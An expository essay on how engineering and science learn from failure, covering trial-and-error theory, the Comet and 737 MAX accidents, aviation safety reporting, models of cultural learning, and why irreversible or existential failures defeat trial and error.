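# Learning from failure in science and engineering when the first failure is irreversible

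## How trial and error produces reliable knowledge

In trial and error, people try something, observe the result, work out what went wrong and try again. Engineers learned much of what they know about bridges, boilers, aircraft and reactors this way, and several philosophers have argued that scientific theories improve by a similar process. The method works only if somebody survives each failure and has the means to use its lesson, as when a builder finds out why a bridge fell and builds the next one differently.

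That dependence became a practical problem in the twentieth century, as some technologies grew large enough for one mistake to do widespread or permanent damage. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere. They pointed out that some environmental policies put billions of people at risk at once, and that a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover.

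Here, a trial is any action whose result the person acting cannot fully predict, such as building a new bridge, running an experiment or introducing a regulation. An error is a difference between the result people wanted or expected and the result they got. Feedback is the information that makes the error known. The learner is the person, company, industry or civilisation that must survive the failure to use its lesson.

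### The trial-and-error loop

Morone and Woodhouse describe trial and error in five steps. A regulator establishes a policy, observes its effects, tries to correct any unwanted ones, observes the new outcome, and then corrects again. An engineer can follow the same steps with a design. The last two steps are easy to overlook, but they matter because every correction is itself a trial. For example, a stiffer beam adds weight, which may overload a pier that was sound before.

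Trial and error requires only that the learner notice a bad result and be able to change something. The alternative, which Morone and Woodhouse call the analytic approach, is to prevent mistakes through careful thought. The decision maker lists every available action, predicts the consequences of each, estimates how likely they are, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum of p(o | a) × V(o) over all outcomes *o*, where p is the probability of the outcome given the action and V is its worth. Nobody can do this calculation for a complex problem, because the outcomes are unknown, the causal models are weak, and people disagree about the values.

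### Conjectures, refutations and blind variation

The loop can improve a design, but whether it can produce knowledge is less obvious, because no run of successes proves a general claim. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this difficulty. In *Science*, a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, Popper (1957) argued that observations can never establish a universal theory, since the next one may contradict it, but that a single contrary observation can refute it. If theory T implies result O, then the absence of O shows that T is false, but finding O does not show that T is true. Scientists therefore make conjectures, try to refute them, and provisionally keep those that survive.

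Popper thought that confirmations are easy to find, and that a successful test supports a theory only when the theory ran a real risk of failing it. As a young man, he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", but to Popper the explanation showed only that the theory could accommodate any case. He contrasted Adler's theory with Einstein's, which predicted that starlight bends near the sun. Astronomers tested that prediction during an eclipse in 1919, and Einstein's theory would have failed if they had found no bending.

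Popper acknowledged that an amoeba also proceeds by trial and error. Scientists differ because they look for errors on purpose and state their ideas so that an idea can be eliminated without the person who holds it. In his phrase, theories "suffer in our stead". When nature forces people to discard a supposed law, he added, "if we live we may try again". He made little of the condition that we live, and it hardly matters for a theory on paper. It does matter for a full-scale bridge or reactor, because the people using it undergo the test along with the idea. Popper also didn't want people to drop an idea at the first setback, because those who accept defeat too easily may never find out that they were nearly right.

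The American psychologist Donald Campbell extended the argument from science to learning in general. He described a process of blind variation and selective retention, which generates variants, selects among them, and preserves the ones selected. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, present this as the form of explanation best suited to cases of fit, where one thing matches the demands of another. Campbell claimed that all genuine increases in knowledge rest on such a process. The claim may be empty, since by definition nobody could have foreseen knowledge that is really new. *Universal Selection Theory*, a defence of his view, concedes that the theory can be stated as a tautology, but holds that it can also be stated in a form that evidence could contradict.

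### How blind the trials are

Campbell's word "blind" caused most of the confusion in this debate. Engineers and chemists do not try things at random. In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2009) found that the debate had mixed up three meanings of the word. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely, undirected if a variant's usefulness does not affect its chance of appearing, and unjustified if nobody knows beforehand whether the variant will prove worthwhile.

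Biologists use the middle meaning, which the philosopher Elliott Sober has defined precisely. Mutation is directed if gene variant *A* is more likely to mutate into *a* than *a* is to mutate into *A*, and the difference exists because *a* has higher fitness.

Kronfeldner argues that scientific ideas are clearly directed by that standard. August Kekulé used his knowledge of chemistry both to arrive at the idea that benzene forms a ring and to judge it. She calls this overlap between producing and judging ideas "coupling". Variation is undirected only when there is no coupling, but it is unjustified whenever coupling is incomplete. Popper had accepted by 1974 that prior knowledge guides hypotheses, and Campbell settled on "unjustified" as his meaning of "blind". The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who updated the theory in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*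 (2022), has spoken of degrees of blindness, but Kronfeldner denies that blindness in the biologists' sense comes in degrees. On her reading, the two sides agree about most of the facts and disagree over the word "blind".

The weakest meaning is enough for engineering. A designer would get the design right the first time and need no trials if the coupling were complete, but with anything less, even an expert's design will contain some errors that only a trial or a check will find.

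Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, adopted Campbell's model in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He used "blind" to mean that designers could not foresee how a variant would turn out, however much they thought about it. In a later study of retractable landing gear, he argued that hindsight makes past designers look better informed than they were. In the early 1930s John Northrop fitted fast aircraft with fixed wheels in streamlined casings, which was a sensible design at the speeds of the day, although retractable wheels now seem the obvious choice. Vincenti also stressed that engineers run many trials by proxy, in wind tunnels and calculations, before anyone flies.

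Popper wanted trial and error to lead to true theories, though he noted that engineers rely with confidence on formulae they know to be false. The engineers Vincenti described want a design that works, and a rough approximation will often do. The civil engineer Henry Petroski was closer to Popper. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), he treated each new structure as a hypothesis that it will carry its loads, and a collapse as the refutation. He said less than Campbell or Vincenti about where designs come from, and more about what happens to engineers who have gone a long time without seeing a collapse.

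### What the loop needs

Morone and Woodhouse argue that for trial and error to work well, errors must have bearable effects and understandable feedback must arrive fairly soon. They treat both conditions as matters of degree. Engineering practice suggests expanding the list to six conditions, because feedback can fail in more than one way and a lesson is useful only when somebody can apply it.

Trial and error requires being able to try again after a failure. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, where a poor shape lost them only an afternoon. The next year they made hundreds of flights in the glider they built from the results.

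For trial and error to work, errors have to become visible, preferably soon. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. During such a feedback delay (the time between making an error and being able to see it), people keep repeating the error. When the delay comes from the length of a project, running several trials in parallel can help. The managers of the Manhattan Project did not have time to try methods of enriching uranium one at a time, so they pursued several at once.

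The learner also has to identify what caused the result. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford, systematically changing features such as pitch and blade shape so that they could trace a change in performance to a change in the propeller. Vincenti made these tests one of his main cases. Such control is rare outside the laboratory. Morone and Woodhouse observe that if a police force puts more officers on patrol and crime falls, the cause may be the economy or even the weather, so another force that copies the tactic may not get the same result.

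Testing on a small scale can keep failures survivable. In the early 1950s, nuclear engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They let water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the fear was mistaken, and went on to design boiling-water power stations. If they had been right, the instability would have occurred in a small experimental reactor rather than a power station.

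A failure can inform later designs only if somebody retains the lesson. In 1854 a storm twisted the deck of the Wheeling suspension bridge, in what is now West Virginia, until it fell, and wind damaged several other suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. Petroski argued that the leading bridge designers of the 1930s had largely lost sight of these cases. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) imagined a disaster that destroyed all machines and everyone's skill in using them. He thought civilisation might recover, after much suffering, if the libraries survived, but that recovery would take many millennia if they were destroyed too. The figure is a guess, but the thought experiment separates what people remember from what they have written down.

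Finally, the learner needs the power to change the design. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators changed their rules on operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures. The power to make changes does not guarantee good ones, and some critics thought that regulators overreacted to such incidents. Pesticide regulators, by contrast, had too little capacity to make changes. Most of the products in use in the 1980s were approved under older rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency had enough staff to examine only a few dozen pesticide chemicals closely each year.

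Trial and error can sometimes still work when one of the conditions it needs is missing. Morone and Woodhouse advise decision makers to create the missing condition where they can, for example by guarding against the worst consequences before they start or by controlling the other factors that affect the result.

### What a working design leaves unknown

If a bridge is still standing, its owners know that it can carry more than the heaviest load it has met so far, but not how much more. A bridge with five times the strength it needs and a bridge with only 10% to spare have the same service record. A collapse is more informative because it shows that the bridge's strength was no greater than the load at that moment, and the wreckage may show which part gave way first. Ordinary service is seldom a severe test, so engineers can learn more from success by deliberately loading a structure beyond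 its expected use, which is Popper's point about risky tests.

Petroski concluded from this that each successful bridge gives the next designer a reason to use less steel or to reach further with the same form, because strength costs money and a design that has never failed looks stronger than it needs to be. In an invented example, the first bridge has four times the strength it needs, and each later bridge has 10 per cent less strength than the one before. The next thirteen bridges all stand, and the one after them falls. The last bridge to stand has a margin of under 2 per cent (4 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 1.02), but nothing in its record distinguishes it from the first.

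The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the usual example. The Golden Gate Bridge, finished in 1937, had a stiffening truss 25 feet deep for a main span of 4,200 feet, a ratio of 1 to 168. The Tacoma bridge, which opened in July 1940, had girders 8 feet deep for a span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350. Its designers relied on a theory that correctly showed that the weight of a long suspension bridge helps hold it steady under traffic, and a series of successful bridges seemed to confirm it. But the theory did not account for how wind can twist a light, shallow deck. The bridge collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. No person died, and the replacement, which opened in 1950 after wind-tunnel tests, had a truss 33 feet deep.

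Petroski also suggested that major bridge failures recur roughly once every professional generation. He drew on a 1977 study by Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, who had noticed that such failures came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, about thirty years apart. He thought this happened because the engineers who introduce a new kind of bridge know which of its assumptions are doubtful, while their successors adopt the design without those doubts. The explanation is plausible, but the regular spacing is weak evidence for it, because five collapses picked out of many could be evenly spaced by chance. The collapses also don't all fit the explanation. The inquiry into the 1879 Tay Bridge disaster in Scotland blamed bad construction and maintenance as well as bad design.

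## What shared records and many independent practitioners add

The bridge designers of the 1930s repeated a mistake that had already caused failures for earlier engineers. The usual protection against this is a shared record of failures that people who did not experience them can consult and act on. It lets companies correct their designs after a competitor's accident, and it preserves the lesson even when everyone in the accident has died. Commercial aviation keeps an unusually thorough record, and two crashes in 1954 show how much work goes into a single entry.

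### The Comet crashes

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers in scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference of about 8.25 pounds per square inch, roughly 50 percent more than usual. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once. Metal that easily bears a load once may crack after bearing it thousands of times, a process engineers call fatigue.

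De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue and thought they had allowed for it. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure, and both the company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, when regulators began to propose repeated-loading tests, the company also pressurised a front section about 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The aircraft was meant to last about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

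On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba at about 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while a committee of engineers listed everything that might have gone wrong. They thought fire was the most likely cause, looked for fatigue mainly in the wings, and ordered many modifications. The chairman of the Air Registration Board told the minister that these would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March, though nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

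Sir Arnold Hall, who directed the government's aeronautical laboratory at Farnborough, then decided to test a whole cabin. His staff put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights into a tank, filled both the tank and the cabin with water, and repeatedly pumped extra water into and out of the cabin to simulate flights. With compressed air, a burst would have had the force of a 500-pound bomb and would probably have destroyed the evidence of its origin. Water hardly compresses, so the engineers could find where a tear began, mend it and continue testing. The cabin failed at a window corner after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060.

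Strain gauges near a similar corner then gave an estimated stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch, about two-thirds of what the metal could bear. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, and fatigue starts where the stress is highest.

The tank test showed that a Comet could fail in this way, but investigators needed the wreckage to learn whether one had. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras, and salvage crews recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft's structure. Investigators also dropped wooden models from a balloon. The models were built to break at the suspected place, and the pieces fell in the pattern investigators had inferred from the wreckage. They widened the search, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside an aerial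 window. Paint marks and scratches on the wings matched pieces of the cabin, so the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole. The Naples aircraft lay much deeper. The minister told the House of Commons that salvage had been impossible and that the court could give no positive answer about that crash (Hansard, 1955).

One expert witness, W. Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully persuaded. He argued that if 3,000 flights was a fair estimate of the cabin's average life, two failures at 1,290 and 900 flights were improbable. The Farnborough engineers replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more, and that the three lives in question differed by a factor of little more than three. Tye could not name a cause they had failed to consider, and the court accepted the engineers' explanation.

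De Havilland had drawn its confidence from a fatigue test on a front section that it had earlier tested at twice the working pressure. The earlier test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which reduced the stress there in later, gentler cycles and made the section more durable. No Comet in service had been strengthened this way. The court called this at least a partial explanation for the good fatigue result, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats it as the main one.

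### How other manufacturers used the finding

British regulators changed their rules in 1956 to require a repeated-loading test on a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The consultancy Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* adds that de Havilland published what it had learned in its own journal and discussed it with organisations overseas. The article cites no documents from the companies that received this information, so how much each learned this way is uncertain.

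The Comet was a "safe-life" design, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and repair or replace it before then. Boeing's 707 was "fail-safe", which meant that other parts could carry the load if one cracked, and the structure had features designed to stop cracks from spreading. This approach can make an aircraft heavier, but it tolerates a mistake in the estimate of fatigue life. The 707's prototype first flew in July 1954, months before the court reported on the Comet, so the report cannot have been the origin of Boeing's fail-safe design, although people often present the design as a response to the Comet. The Comet findings gave the industry a strong reason to prefer an approach that some manufacturers were already using.

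The lesson was also incomplete. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail to fatigue, and in 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from an Aloha Airlines 737. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) includes both accidents, along with the Comet, as cases that taught engineers further lessons. Current rules combine the two older approaches in a standard called damage tolerance, which requires an aircraft to remain safe with specified damage until an inspection can find it.

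The industry and its later passengers benefited most from De Havilland's discovery. The company itself gained little. By the time its redesigned Comet began airline service in October 1958, the same month as the 707, it had lost its lead.

### Investigation without blame

The Comet court considered who was responsible as well as what had happened, and it cleared de Havilland because the company had followed what was then good practice. When one inquiry considers both questions, pilots or engineers who expect punishment may keep quiet, and investigators may never learn what they need to know.

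Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty overseen by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), separates accident investigation from blame. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, though courts can still apportion blame or liability in separate proceedings. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft may send representatives, so the people who can change the design hear about the evidence early. Investigators are supposed to send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one within a year if they can.

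Investigations of this kind often miss errors that end harmlessly, because they usually begin after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

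The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects safety reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. They send the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the relevant authorities of hazards, and put reports in a public database. The FAA funds the system but may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard does not measure how often it occurs, and a rise may mean only that more crews have heard of the problem.

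The accident record has gaps too. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that only 63 per cent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met states' obligations under the Chicago Convention. The share ranged from 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19 per cent in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. The world therefore learns less from accidents in Africa than from those in any other region. Poor reporting may not be a cause of Africa's high accident rate, since a country with too little money for investigators may also have too little for runways and inspections.

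### What happened to the accident rate

Flying has become far safer over the same decades. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Fatal accidents have also become rarer, according to IATA, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

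Airlines had eight fatal accidents across 38.7 million flights in 2025, the latest year, compared with a five-year average of six. The accidents killed 394 people on board, over 77 per cent of them in two crashes, in India and the United States. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because if fatal accidents occur independently at an average of six a year, about a quarter of years will have eight or more by chance.

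It is hard to say how much of the long decline is due to shared records. Engines, weather radar, simulators and collision warnings improved over the same period, and we can't observe what would have happened without accident investigation. But many of these improvements were responses to particular accidents. Collision warnings, for example, were developed in large part because of a series of mid-air collisions.

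### A lesson that arrived in time but was not applied

A shared record prevents a second accident only if somebody corrects the fault before it recurs. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Its new flight-control function, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and because that sensor was faulty, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The day before, a different crew had recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft, but they did not report it fully enough to keep the aircraft on the ground.

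Investigators quickly understood the outline of the problem. Within ten days Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the faulty sensor readings and told pilots to respond with an existing procedure, switching off the electric motors that moved the tail's stabiliser. Boeing began rewriting the software while the aircraft kept flying. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, according to the US House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020). Officials judged that the warning to pilots would hold the risk down until the new software was ready.

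On 10 March 2019, before Boeing had finished the software, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew had switched off the stabiliser's motors, as instructed, but could not then move it by hand. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

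In 1954 the authorities let the Comet fly again without knowing what had gone wrong, whereas in 2018 they knew most of what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX but relied on a temporary remedy that they had not tested well enough. The MAX was also in much wider use. Boeing had delivered more than 380 of them by March 2019, so hundreds of crews were in effect testing the remedy every day while the company's engineers worked on a permanent fix.

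### Skill and the number of learners

Records are one way for people to learn from each other. Another is distributed practice, in which many people or groups do similar work separately and copy what works best. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed a mathematical account of its value in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass their teacher by luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of these. The average change in skill per generation is

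Δz = −α + β(ln N + ε)

Here z is skill and N is the number of learners. α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for difficult skills. β measures how much the copies vary, and ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The second part of the equation is the expected advantage of the best of N copies over a typical one. Skill grows when N is greater than e^(α/β − ε) and declines when N is smaller.

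Suppose that α is 5 and β is 1. The threshold is then e^4.423, or about 83 people. In a group of 200, skill rises by about 0.88 in each generation (−5 + 5.30 + 0.58), and in a group of 40 it falls by about 0.73. For a harder skill, with α at 6, the threshold is about 227 people. Because the change in skill depends on the logarithm of the population size N, each increase of 1 in α multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

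Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools, and the rest of their toolkit was simple when Europeans arrived. Henrich argued that an isolated population of a few thousand was too small to maintain the hardest skills.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. They showed players of a computer game how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The players then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and could learn from other members' attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, and more often improved on it and kept both skills. The experiment supports the direction of Henrich's effect, though a session among at most 16 players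 is very different from a population of thousands over many generations.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the model as an account of prehistory. They argued that its result depends on implausible assumptions, above all that learners can identify and copy the best practitioner in the population. In small societies children often learn mainly from their parents, and population size then matters much less. They also argued that the evidence conflicts with the model's prediction, since studies of hunter-gatherers have generally not found more complex toolkits in larger populations. The first objection is weaker for modern engineering, because a designer can study the best aircraft in the world without meeting its builders. The second is a reason not to treat the equation as an established law.

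In Henrich's model, a good drawing or accident report reduces α, because less gets lost in copying, so a smaller community can sustain a difficult technology. More practitioners raise N only if they can learn from each other, because N is the number of people who exchange knowledge. If a thousand workshops keep their methods secret, each is closer to a separate group with an N of one.

### When less communication helps

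Sharing every result with everyone immediately can sometimes make a research community more likely to choose the wrong method. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated researchers choosing between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses whichever method seems better, sees the results, and shares them with certain colleagues. When everyone shared with everyone, the community settled on a method faster but was wrong more often than when each researcher shared only with two neighbours in a ring.

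The cause is an unlucky early result. Suppose the old method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 51 per cent. The new method still has about a 38 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than 50 times in 100 trials. If everybody hears of that result at once, they may all abandon the new method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, some researchers have not yet heard and keep trying it. In a later paper, Zollman compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

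*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) examined how general the effect is by varying the number of researchers, the number of trials each one ran, and the difference between the methods. Sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data and a very small difference between the methods. Outside that range, almost every community found the better method, and the well-connected ones found it sooner. The example above suggests why, since running 10,000 trials instead of 100 lowers the chance that the new method falls below half from 38 per cent to about 2 per cent.

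Their reply makes Zollman's result a poor argument for restricting accident reports. A cabin bursting after 3,060 pressurisations, when its designers expected 10,000, is a large effect, and delay in spreading the news kills people. The result matters more for choices between designs, where early evidence is often limited. The aircraft industry was better off because Boeing had not copied de Havilland's safe-life approach. But the same independence is dangerous when any one practitioner can cause harm to everyone.

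### How much of the record a learner has to use

A learner may have a full record of failures and use little of it. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), Yin, Wang and colleagues studied people and organisations that failed repeatedly. Their data covered 776,721 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-ups with venture capital, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. They counted an application as a success if it won funding, a start-up if it went public or sold for a high price, and an attack if it killed somebody.

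They began with two simple explanations of eventual success, luck and steady learning. If success were pure luck, performance would not improve between attempts, and long runs of failure would be rare. If people learned steadily, performance would improve and long runs would be even rarer. In the data, performance improved between the first failure and the last one before success, but long runs were more common than luck alone would produce.

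Their model lies between the two. An attempt has many parts, such as the budget and data plan in a grant application, and each part has a quality score from 0 to 1. Before trying again, the learner finds the best version of each part from the last k attempts, with score x\*. The learner then writes a new version, of random quality, with probability (1 − x\*)^α, and otherwise reuses the best one. (This α is unrelated to Henrich's.) The learner therefore tends to keep good parts, but rewrites even these fairly often if α is low.

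In the model, k is the number of recent attempts the learner considers, and the threshold is k = 1/α. If k is below this, a few poor rewrites in a row can push a good version out of the learner's memory, and quality soon stops improving. With a larger k, good versions can last indefinitely, and each attempt takes less time than the one before. If α is 0.6, the threshold is 1.67, so a learner who considers only the last attempt stagnates, while one who considers two makes progress. A learner who considers three eventually improves as fast as one who remembers everything. At that rate, the time for the nth attempt shrinks in proportion to n^−0.375, so the tenth takes about 42 per cent as long as the first.

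The data fit several of the model's predictions. People who eventually succeeded had performed about as well on their first attempts as those who did not, and had failed about as many times. But the time between attempts shrank only among those who eventually succeeded, and the difference was visible from the second attempt. Among grant applicants, using only the timing of the first three failures, it was possible to rank a random eventual success above a random non-success about 70 per cent of the time. The evidence for early gains in quality was less consistent. Among eventually successful applicants, the improvement from the first application to the second was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

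These findings do not establish that using more past failures causes success. Yin and colleagues did not observe how many earlier attempts people considered, but inferred it from the timing of their attempts. A scientist with a larger staff or encouraging comments from reviewers might reapply sooner and win more often. The model also leaves out learning from other people's failures, which is how Boeing benefited from the Comet investigation.

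Another difficulty is that the comparison group consists of those who made no new attempt for at least five years after their last failure. A scientist who lost interest in a project and a terrorist group that the police had broken up would look alike in these data, though only the scientist could have tried again.

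## When a failure is irreversible, and for whom

A failure is irreversible for a learner that can neither restore what it lost nor try again. Others can still learn from the same failure. A bankrupt start-up cannot make another attempt, but its founders may start a new company and its competitors can study its mistakes.

### Who can still learn

*Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines irreversibility relative to the party affected. Pols and Romijn propose that a change is irreversible for a party X if its effects will probably last for at least X's lifetime, X cannot acquire the means to undo them, and X has reason to regard what it lost as irreplaceable. X can be anything from one person to all of humanity. In Tanzania, for example, the government has leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country will get the land back, but the smallholders who farmed it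 will be dead by then, so the change is irreversible for them. Pols and Romijn call this local irreversibility. A change is universally irreversible if all of humanity could not undo it, as when the last speaker of a language dies.

The Comet crash near Elba was final for the people aboard, but de Havilland and the rest of the industry could learn from it. Similarly, NASA lost the uncrewed Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of ground software supplied thruster data in imperial units and another expected metric ones. The loss ended the mission, which had only one spacecraft, but NASA investigated the error and put its next orbiter around Mars two years later.

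People outside a failure can learn from it even when it is irreversible for those inside. Human extinction would leave no human to learn from it, because no company, agency or country would be outside it. People outside a failure also need evidence of what went wrong. When a ship disappears without trace, shipbuilders can learn almost nothing from the loss.

An irreversible loss can also make later losses harder to reverse. Pols and Romijn point out that a community that has lost resources or institutions is less able to recover from the next harm. Similarly, a manufacturer that spends all its reserves on recalling one faulty product may not survive a second recall of the same size.

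### Permanent, costly and slow losses

One objection to distinguishing irreversible failures from other failures is that any act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, because time runs in only one direction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses this objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). A person who plays tennis instead of working can never get that afternoon back. If a government builds a road in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that May, even if a later government removes the road.

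The objection shows that "irreversible" needs a definition, but the word is still useful. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. A patient with a broken leg can recover even though no physical process runs exactly backwards, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the patient can recover. Pols and Romijn add that a definition under which nothing is irreversible is just as useless as one under which everything is, and nothing would be irreversible if we assumed unlimited time, energy and money. Their definition avoids both problems by referring to X's lifetime and the means X can actually obtain.

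Irreversibility is also different from the size of the harm. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but nobody takes elaborate precautions against it. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a vast disaster, but humanity as a whole could still recover. Cost is harder to separate from irreversibility. Sunstein suggests that there may be no sharp line between them, because people can restore many damaged things, including forests, at some price. For a particular learner, though, a loss becomes irreversible when repairing it costs more than the learner can pay. A large carmaker can survive a billion-dollar recall that would put a small one out of business.

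Whether a slow recovery makes a failure irreversible also depends on the learner. An aquifer that takes three centuries to clear is lost to the town that drinks from it, but not to humanity. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) calls such losses relatively irreversible, as opposed to categorically irreversible ones such as extinction, which no amount of time will undo. It reviews 91 scientific articles that make substantial use of the concepts in its title and finds that only about a quarter define them. Readers of the others may not be able to tell whether "irreversible" means for a few decades or for ever.

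### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied these distinctions to humanity as a whole in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. A fatal illness is personal and terminal, the genocide of a people is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable. An existential catastrophe is global and terminal because it either causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential.

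Bostrom argued that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would be in a position to learn from an existential catastrophe. Humanity has never suffered one, so its habits and institutions come from experience with other hazards, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he concluded that people must anticipate existential risks and get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time".

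Human extinction has no precedent, but there is still some evidence about the risk. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate how often large ones occur, and that extinction is common among other species, but he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because no one could ever find extinction in their own species' past.

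Almost by definition, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and try again. Extinction leaves no survivors. Bostrom's later paper also includes cases in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The survivors might fully understand what went wrong, but they would lack the power to correct it, which trial and error requires.

The claim is true by definition, so the disagreement is over which dangers belong in the category. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, since people live in many places and in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Bostrom similarly thinks that a claim of permanent collapse needs its own explanation, because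 one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually, even after a global nuclear war.

An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that humans lack the power to build a weapon that could kill everyone and are strong enough to recover from the errors that come with normal scientific progress. Past recoveries give this view some support, but they all followed disasters that left enough people and resources to recover with, so they are weak evidence about a new technology that could do more damage than any earlier one.

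The most useful reply to Bostrom is that smaller failures may come first. Suppose one in ten failures of some technology would be final and the rest would leave survivors who could learn. The first failure then has a 90 per cent chance of being survivable. But if people change nothing afterwards, the chance that the first seven are all survivable is only 48 per cent (0.9⁷). Early failures therefore help only if people correct the right fault in time. They may also mislead, since a small failure may have a different cause from a large one.

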